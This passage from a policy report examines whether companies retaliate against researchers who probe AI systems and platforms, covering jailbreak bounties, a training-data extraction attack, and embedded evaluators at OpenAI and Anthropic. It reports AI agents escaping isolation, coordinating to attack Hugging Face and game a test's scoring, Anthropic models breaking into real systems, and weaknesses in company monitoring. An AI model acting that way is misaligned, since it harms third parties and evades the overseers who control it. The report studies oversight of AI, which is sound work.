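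These programs let people use a model to examine other systems. A security engineer can ask for help with a flaw in her employer's software, but acceptance doesn't authorize her to study how the model itself fails. Members have also complained about the programs. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily. In August 2026 five researchers lost their places in OpenAI's program. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them that "this was an issue on our end". There is no sign that the five had criticized the company, but the episode shows how easily members can lose access.

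Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, come closer to the safe harbor proposal. In August 2024, Anthropic announced an invitation-only bounty of up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated its biological safeguards, but participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bounty it launched that October. Bounties can help companies find and fix serious flaws, but they are much less suited to researchers who want to inform the public, because the company picks the questions and may control publication.

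### Copyright law and bypassing safeguards

Contracts and account bans are the main risk to testers, but American copyright law adds another. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue under it, and violating it willfully for profit can be a crime. The law applies whether or not the defendant accepted any terms, as in Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity.

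It is unclear whether the law covers AI safeguards. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people controls how the chatbot behaves, which may not count as controlling access to a copyrighted work. A developer might answer that its model is software, which copyright can protect, and that the filter helps control access to it.

In 2023 a petitioner asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected the request in October 2024 on the Office's advice. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that most of the obstacles came from the companies' own rules for their services. This reasoning suggests that many testers don't need an exemption, but it doesn't bind courts, so a cautious university lawyer would still prefer to have one. The next round of exemptions is due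 in 2027.

The Justice Department's policy of not charging people for good-faith security research has a similar gap. It defines this research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to one ethnic group.

No developer is known to have sued an independent safety researcher on these grounds. The closest example Longpre and colleagues give comes from a commercial dispute. After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. This showed that a developer was willing to describe adversarial prompting as hacking.

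### Why developers restrict testing

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told reporters that asking a model to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. An attacker would send the same prompt, and the model's developer often knows little about the person who sent it. Begeek reports that Anley compared such a model to a hammer, which a builder needs but which can also be used as a weapon.

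Attackers' questions may look harmless. OpenAI banned the accounts of one hostile group whose queries drew mainly on publicly available information, including research into free tools for controlling computers remotely. A student could have asked many of the same questions. A developer also can't just believe people who say they are researchers, because attackers would soon say the same.

Attackers are rare, which makes mistakes almost unavoidable. Imagine a service with 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent account in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any search for rare offenders:

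| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | About 10,000 |

About 11 of every 12 flagged accounts would belong to innocent people, even though the detector is very accurate. Security researchers would probably be overrepresented among them, because their work looks more like an attack than most people's does. A wrongful flag is therefore poor evidence that a company has a grudge. But if most flagged people are innocent, a company should not rely on the flag alone, and should have someone review the case before a ban or very soon afterwards.

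Findings about safeguards can also have serious consequences for the developer. In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, at least partly because of a report that users could get around their protections, according to Begeek. It had partly lifted the restrictions by late July. A company in that position has a public safety reason to discourage jailbreaks and a strong commercial reason to discourage people from publishing them. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason is behind its actions.

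Strict safeguards can also obstruct defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models. They refused many of the requests, apparently because the logs looked like an attack in progress. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the episode. Attackers can download GLM too, so a ban is probably less effective against a determined attacker than against a researcher who needs to study that particular company's model.

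### Midjourney bans Reid Southen

In December 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that Midjourney's latest image generator could produce near-copies of frames from well-known movies. He posted examples on social media. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, described them in the magazine IEEE Spectrum under a headline about a "visual plagiarism problem".

Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation, according to Longpre and colleagues. They add that suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten penalties for this kind of work. It warned that if a user knowingly infringed someone's rights and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect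 that money from You".

A researcher can show that an image generator copies films only by getting it to copy them. Midjourney could argue that Southen broke its rules by deliberately generating images he believed infringed copyright, and a company facing lawsuits over such images has good reason to forbid them. But Southen was exposing the infringement rather than trying to profit from it, so the rule's purpose hardly applied to him.

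The timing points to retaliation, since the bans followed his posts and the new terms appeared in the same month. But there are no internal documents to confirm this, and Midjourney gave him no reason that anyone could check. It is less clear whether Midjourney singled him out. Many users must have made pictures of film characters, but Midjourney suspended accounts more often than other developers did, and nobody has counted how many people lost theirs for the same offense. In early 2024 Midjourney had no public API, no access program for researchers and no safe harbor, so a banned researcher had no approved way to continue.

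Midjourney probably retaliated, although most of the evidence comes from Southen and a paper he helped write. The bans did little to suppress the finding. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 and used images of their own characters as evidence. Unlike a film studio, which can pay lawyers to establish what a generator copies, an artist who finds the same problem in his own work may have only his user account to investigate with.

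### ChatGPT warns people who repeat a data extraction test

On 28 November 2023 a team including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, reported that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of its training data word for word. They had recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200, and some contained real people's contact details. The finding contradicted a common assumption that training a model to be a polite assistant also stops it from repeating its training data.

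The researchers told OpenAI about their findings at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, the usual period in a later proposal by Longpre and colleagues. Within about a week of publication, when people tried to repeat the test, ChatGPT stopped and displayed a warning that the content might violate its policies or terms.

OpenAI's response was mild. There is no report that it banned the researchers, threatened them or complained about their paper. The warning appeared soon after a damaging finding, but it applied to anyone who entered the same kind of request. Even if the finding embarrassed OpenAI, the company had good reason to block these requests, because allowing them would have let strangers extract private information.

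The warning is better understood as a patch than as retaliation, but it still made the flaw harder to study. The researchers distinguished between blocking one way of extracting the data and removing the memorized data from the model. Someone who ran the published test a month later would have seen a warning and might have concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem, even though the model could still have contained the same passages.

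Meta offered researchers better terms. Its security safe harbor covered people who found ways to "leak or extract training data" from Llama 2, though Meta kept sole discretion over who qualified. Meanwhile, another developer was warning users who tried to reproduce the same problem.

### OpenAI warns users who probe hidden reasoning

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company kept the model's full reasoning private and showed users a summary written by the model. Within days, people who had tried to see the full reasoning were posting emails from OpenAI telling them to stop or risk losing access to the model. Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty for generative AI at Mozilla, received a warning. Some users said they had only asked about the model's reasoning.

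When it launched the model, OpenAI had explained why it would hide the reasoning from users. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it thought this required leaving the reasoning uncensored and therefore unsuitable for users. It also cited "competitive advantage". A rival could train a cheaper model on the reasoning if it were public.

The second reason is now part of OpenAI's usage policies, which state that users "must not attempt to extract protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards. The clause is in the section on training rival models, which OpenAI revised in October 2026. OpenAI argues there that a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards. This risk is real, and it gives the company a safety argument for a restriction that also protects its business.

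These warnings do not qualify as a retaliatory closure because no damaging finding came first. OpenAI acted within days of releasing the model, before outsiders had learned much about its reasoning. It had also openly stated a commercial motive, which makes a hidden one less likely. The emails seem to have gone to anyone whose prompts triggered a detector, and Figueroa's role paying people to find flaws apparently did not affect whether he received one.

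The summary could help a user follow an answer, but a researcher could not check whether it left something out. The full reasoning was the natural place to look for signs that a model had noticed a test or considered misleading the user. A threat of suspension therefore harms safety research even when a company makes it for commercial reasons. Researchers could still study the model's answers, but they could read everything a model wrote only if they used downloadable reasoning models.

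### OpenAI bans a researcher by mistake

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI banned the account of a researcher known as log4j, telling him that he had broken its rules on "Cyber Abuse". Two days earlier, he had published a description of how he took apart and analyzed the software of his own 2025 Samsung television with help from OpenAI's tools. He also lost about $500 in credit. He said that he had studied only his own device and had never used OpenAI's models to look for or build malicious exploits.

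The ban angered other programmers, including Eric S. Raymond, a veteran of the open-source movement. On 26 October an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" replied to Raymond that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the boundary was hard to draw. He said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had never banned reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it) and that the company was fixing the problem. On 3 November OpenAI told log4j by email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account. It apologized and restored his access 11 days after the ban, 凤凰网 reports.

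OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain by silencing him, since his work embarrassed Samsung, if anyone. The timing does look worse than in some of the other cases, because OpenAI banned him two days after he published. But there is unusually good evidence from inside the company that the ban was an error. An employee explained the error before OpenAI reversed the ban, and the company then admitted it in writing. The stated reason for the ban proved wrong when checked, and OpenAI itself withdrew it.

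OpenAI had also supported very similar work elsewhere. The security firm Calif thanked OpenAI for "partnering with us" on the project described in its *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*, in which Codex took control of a Samsung television. Calif went further than log4j says he did, and OpenAI probably treated them differently because it knew who Calif was. OpenAI was being selective, but to favor a partner rather than to target a critic.

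The ban was almost certainly a mistake. It shows why the timing of other bans should be read cautiously, because an automatic system will sometimes close an account just after its owner publishes something. A company could equally call a deliberate ban a mistake once people complain. OpenAI's emailed explanation is credible here because the company had no motive to ban log4j. It would have been much less convincing if log4j had spent October testing ChatGPT's safeguards.

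A mistake can still do a lot of damage. OpenAI took 11 days to correct this one, even though the case had attracted widespread attention, and a less prominent researcher might have waited longer. The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed might not have helped log4j unless he had registered his project through a recognized institution. A quick, independent appeal open to everyone would have been more useful to him.

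The email didn't mention reverse engineering or announce a change of policy, though 凤凰网 treats the reversal as OpenAI's official approval of such work. The clearest statement that it is allowed came from an employee's social media post, which would do little to protect the next researcher whose account the system flags.

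## Companies that gave outsiders more access after a failure

Some companies have responded to an embarrassing failure by giving outsiders more access. Twitter offered prizes in 2021 to people who could find bias in its software, and Facebook let academics run experiments on consenting users during the 2020 election. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic brought outside evaluators into their offices. These cases count against a general rule that criticism leads companies to restrict access, though only Twitter's offer was open to everyone.

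### Twitter pays people to find bias

Twitter used a machine learning model to decide which part of a large photograph to show in a preview. The model predicted where people would look first, and Twitter cropped the picture around that point. In September 2020 users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and found that the preview often showed the white face. A widely shared test used photos of Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama. Twitter replied that it had found no racial bias before releasing the model, but that it clearly had more work to do.

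Three Twitter researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, published their analysis of the cropping model in May 2021. They paired photographs of people from different groups and counted how often the model chose each one. By their measure, the results departed from equal treatment by 8% in favor of women over men and by 4% in favor of white people over Black people. They did not confirm another complaint that the model cropped pictures to women's bodies. They mainly concluded that users should decide how to crop their own photographs. Twitter had already begun showing most pictures whole on phones.

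Twitter then released the model's code and ran a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that August. Entrants had about a week, and prizes totaled $7,000. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces and gradually altered them until the model rated them as more eye-catching. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other winners showed that the model tended to crop out elderly and disabled people, and that it rated English text above Arabic.

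Outsiders found several biases that Twitter's published analysis had not covered, at very little cost to the company. But Twitter also risked little, because users had already exposed the problem and the company was giving up on automatic cropping anyway. It did not offer a prize for finding faults in the far more important system that ranked people's feeds.

Rumman Chowdhury led the team that ran the contest. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk took over, Twitter laid off about half its staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team. Cuts that broad are weak evidence that Musk wanted to punish the team for its findings, but they do show that outsiders can't rely on a voluntary program once the managers who supported it have gone.

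### Facebook's 2020 election studies

Facebook announced its election project on 31 August 2020, after years of criticism over its part in the 2016 campaign. Two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, led the outside team and chose 15 colleagues. Facebook did not pay the academics, who designed the studies with its researchers and registered their plans in advance. The academics had final control over the content of the papers. Facebook could object on privacy or legal grounds, but not because it disliked a result.

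Facebook kept the raw data, however, and its employees ran the analyses on it. The first four papers appeared in July 2023:

| What the researchers studied | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing posts in time order, without Facebook's or Instagram's ranking | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Users spent less time there and saw more political and untrustworthy content, with no detectable change in polarization |
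| Removing reshared posts | About 23,000 | Users saw less political news and knew less about the news, with no detectable change in polarization |
| Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third | About 23,000 | No detectable change in political attitudes |
| Which political news people saw | 208 million | Conservatives and liberals saw largely different news, and most stories that fact-checkers rated false circulated among conservatives |

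Nobody outside the company could have run the three experiments without its help. Researchers can record a feed with a browser extension, but they can't easily use one to learn what would have happened if Facebook had ranked the same posts differently for three months.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. He still advised against using the project as a model, and he called its main weakness "independence by permission." The academics could choose their questions, but they depended on Facebook's staff to tell them what data existed and how the company had organized it, so they couldn't ask for records they didn't know about.

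In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made dozens of emergency changes to its feed around the election, while the experiment on time-ordered feeds was running. They estimated that the changes had cut views of misinformation by about a quarter. If so, the experiment compared a time-ordered feed with a normal Facebook feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and its result may not apply to an ordinary month. The original paper included a warning that its findings might not hold in other circumstances.

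The project also didn't stop Facebook from closing access elsewhere. Facebook executives were complaining about CrowdTangle within weeks of the announcement. A year later the company disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson's team at New York University for collecting data without its permission. Tucker, at the same university, continued to work closely with Facebook on the election studies under terms the company had agreed to.

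### OpenAI lets investigators in

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI could stop at least some outside evaluators from publishing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

OpenAI gave outside researchers better terms after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It invited in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages,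 and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary users.

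However, OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and it excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own systems, and its plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They were free to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, apart from the redactions they describe in the text.

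A footnote is more troubling than the redactions because Wijk and colleagues write there that they knew their report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgments while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Researchers who depend on a platform's API may hesitate to publish for similar reasons, but they rarely admit it in print.

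### Who controls publication

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement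 looked much like contract work.

The table compares the terms with those of other work for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

| Work | Company's power over publication | What the outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI, June | Had to approve the text | Disclose that condition |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, August | Could redact non-public information | Say whether important material was missing |
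| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | Disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| METR's high-access assessment at Anthropic, November | Could redact non-public information | Say whether findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
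| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Can request redactions, and bars results about internal-only models | Give the full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had prepared for this in September, when it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is normal when a finding would help attackers. For example, the team that extracted ChatGPT's training data waited 90 days. A delay would be harder to defend if the finding were that OpenAI's own tests were poor.

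The restriction on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly with a model the company had not released. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. If they disagree with OpenAI about access or redactions, they can appeal to its executives and then to the board committee, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance.

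Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

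### METR's access to Anthropic after a critical review

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their conclusions, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

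Five days later METR published a critical review of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. The reviewers had worked under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review, but the company made no redactions.

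There is no sign that METR lost access as a result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August and stayed until 29 October, nine days after the review came out. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. On 5 November METR published two more assessments, neither especially comfortable for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

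This is good evidence that criticism does not always lead to exclusion, but it is a fairly easy test. Anthropic had reviewed the October text before publication, so it may well have known about the criticism when it announced the wider access. Expelling METR a few weeks after such a public promise would have been embarrassing. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would strain the arrangement much more, and nobody knows how Anthropic would respond.

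Better access also did not let the public see much more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since the assessment was about how quickly Anthropic improves its models, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

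Outside scrutiny helped even before METR published anything from this work. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company was gathering transcripts for METR in August when it found a fourth incident in a batch that its first search had missed. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no others as serious.

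### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Between the Hugging Face investigation and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced the dismissals on 9 October and called the matter a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

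The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals might have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have good reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something without permission. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, particularly when an outsider is examining unreleased models. Without the messages or the investigation's findings, nobody outside the company can tell whether the researchers broke an ordinary rule or OpenAI enforced one selectively.

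On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and the following month named it as an embedded assessor. But assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who has just seen three colleagues fired may say less, even if the firings were justified. The limits on Apollo Research's conversations are therefore more serious than they would be at a company with no such dispute.

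### Access for a few and access for anyone

A broader objection is that companies may offer access to a chosen few instead of opening it to anyone. An assessor that depends on a company's invitation has reason to stay on good terms with that company. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any further access it requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

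The comparison with banks seems too generous. A bank can't make its supervisors leave, and those supervisors answer to a government that can punish the bank. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

But the objection is weaker as a claim about what has happened so far. Developers restricted uninvited testing before these agreements existed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have closed its API because it now has assessors. The assessors also do work that ordinary account holders could not. Even with generous terms for users, nobody could have worked out from a chat window how about 700 of OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face together.

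An assessor with six weeks and an agreed subject is unlikely to discover that a chatbot gives worse advice in Arabic. Twitter's contest uncovered that kind of bias because people with different interests could test whatever they suspected. Transluce acknowledges that its work can't replace other forms of public oversight, and says it will support wider access for other researchers. OpenAI has not yet offered that access, and its ban on unsolicited safety testing took effect the same month it announced the four assessors.

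## How often damaging research is followed by a loss of access

After damaging findings, some companies have cut researchers off and others have expanded access. NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian university laboratory, argues in *Transparency and Information Integrity* that critical research made platforms displeased with people who called for transparency. That may be right, but the claim is based on earlier scholars' arguments rather than a count. There appears to be no systematic count of closures, bans and legal threats against people who study platforms or AI systems. The nearest equivalents cover security researchers, who look for flaws in software, and people who have applied for platform data.

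### Legal threats to security researchers

In July 2026, the disclose.io project's archive of legal threats, *Research Threats*, listed 75 confirmed incidents. One was Missouri's investigation of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' personal data exposed on a state website. The archive has no incidents from between July 2024 and May 2026, probably because nobody added them. It can't be used to tell how often a threat follows a finding, because it leaves out the flaws that researchers reported without trouble.

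Surveys come closer to giving a rate. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and got usable answers from 110 researchers. Of these, 22% had received a legal threat over their work, and two had been defendants in court. For *Under Pressure* (2026), Doe and Whittaker surveyed 112 security researchers and journalists, and about 53% had received a legal threat. The paper also gives a figure of 69%, which seems to exclude everyone who had never received a threat of any kind.

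The gap between 22% and 53% doesn't show that threats have become more common. The 2017 invitation described a survey about the challenges researchers face, while Doe and Whittaker advertised theirs as a survey about threats, which probably attracted people who had received some. Both surveys also count people rather than studies, so someone who received one angry letter in 20 years counts the same as someone who receives one after every publication.

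In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of respondents who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work, so most threats seem to have failed. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected what they did.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also ran an experiment that produced a true rate. They chose 75 companies in advance, and four security researchers wrote to them asking permission to test a product. The team then recorded every outcome, including silence. After it excluded 22 companies, mostly because it couldn't confirm delivery or had broken off the exchange itself, 53 remained:

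| | Academics | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 33 | 20 |
| Permission granted | 13 (39%) | 2 (10%) |

Four of the companies that agreed wanted editorial control over the published results. The experiment is now nine years old, and it measured companies' willingness to be tested, not retaliation. But its design would suit a study of retaliation, because the researchers listed the companies before they knew how any would respond.

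For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk, covering 130 projects and incidents. Some of the researchers had abandoned projects or kept flaws secret, which an archive of threats would not record. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that even lawyers who had helped hundreds of researchers lacked a complete picture. The interviewees mentioned contract law, including terms of service, more often than anti-hacking law.

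### Refused requests for data

Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 responses to a survey about access to platform data, conducted around the time CrowdTangle closed. The table shows what happened to applications for four of the programs.

| Program | Applied | Accepted | Refused | No outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
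| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German academic project, asks researchers to report their applications for data under the EU's Digital Services Act through its *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*. The results had changed considerably by March 2026, when X had rejected about three quarters of the reported applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*. TikTok had widened its eligibility rules and may have been approving a larger share of applications, or different people may have chosen to report.

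A platform can wrongly refuse researchers access for reasons other than retaliation. DRI, a research organization, won a ruling that X should have given it access, then had to sue again when X refused its request to study Hungary's election, according to toolongdidntread's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. These counts can't show whether companies punish critics, because they don't record whether applicants who had embarrassed a platform did worse than applicants who hadn't.

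Broader surveys mix companies' actions with other dangers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research reported in 2025 that 60% of the researchers it surveyed faced barriers to data and nearly 70% had experienced safety or security threats. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, writes that the survey had 91 respondents and that the threats they described included Venezuelan police confiscating computers. Researchers can also lose an entire program without any platform withdrawing access. Samuel writes that Stanford University dismantled its Internet Observatory, which studied online harms, after congressional subpoenas and lawsuits from conservative groups.

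### The cases compared

The table shows how 14 closures scored on the five tests for retaliation. "Yes" means the evidence on that test points toward retaliation, and a dash means the test doesn't apply. "Contrary" means inside evidence points to another cause.

| Group | Case | Soon after a finding | Inside evidence | Weak stated reason | Critics singled out | Poor replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
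| Direct evidence | TikTok's hashtag search | Yes | Public statement | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| | X sues the Center for Countering Digital Hate | No | Court filings | Yes | Yes | – |
| | X sues Media Matters | Yes | Public threat | Partly | Unclear | – |
| Mixed or unresolved | Facebook's 2018 restrictions | Partly | None | Partly | No | Yes |
| | Facebook bans the New York University team | Partly | None | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
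| | AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project | No | None | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| | CrowdTangle team broken up | Partly | Emails | Partly | No | Yes |
| | CrowdTangle shut down | No | None | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| | Midjourney bans Reid Southen | Yes | None | None given | Unclear | Yes |
| Commercial or other cause | Twitter's API prices | No | Contrary | Partly | No | Yes |
| | Reddit's API prices and limits | No | None | No | No | Yes |
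| | OpenAI's warnings about hidden reasoning | No | None | No | No | Yes |
| | ChatGPT's data extraction warning | Yes | None | No | No | – |
| | OpenAI's mistaken ban of log4j | Yes | Contrary | Yes | No | – |
| Access widened | Twitter's bias contest, Facebook's election studies, evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – |

Timing is a poor guide to whether a company was retaliating. Two of the five closures that clearly followed a finding had an innocent explanation, while X's lawsuit against the Center, one of the clearest cases of retaliation, came almost six months after the report. A poor replacement for the lost access is no better a sign of retaliation, since Reddit and Twitter left researchers with little access for commercial reasons.

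Evidence connecting the decision to the finding separates the groups much better, but partly because the cases were largely grouped by that evidence. The breakup of the CrowdTangle team is the hardest case to place, because the emails show a motive but no order. In the two X lawsuits and at TikTok, the company itself linked its decision to the finding.

### Why the table gives no rate

There is direct evidence of retaliation in three of the 14 closures, or 21%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often closures are retaliatory or how often damaging studies lead to one. These cases are known because journalists, courts or the researchers themselves drew attention to them, and reporters have no follow-up to write when nothing happens after a damaging study.

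Damaging studies that aren't followed by a loss of access are probably common. The Markup's panel, for example, was still running when Facebook banned the New York University team. Some studies lead to improvements. *The Case for Transparency* (2025), from IDDP, a George Washington University institute, credits outside researchers with influencing platforms' policies and enforcement. A list of closures would leave out these cases and make retaliation look more frequent than it is.

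But the known cases also leave out closures that nobody reported. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the AI account suspensions they knew about. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) mentions meetings in which some platforms hinted at possible legal action against researchers and nonprofits. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

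### How often timing is a coincidence

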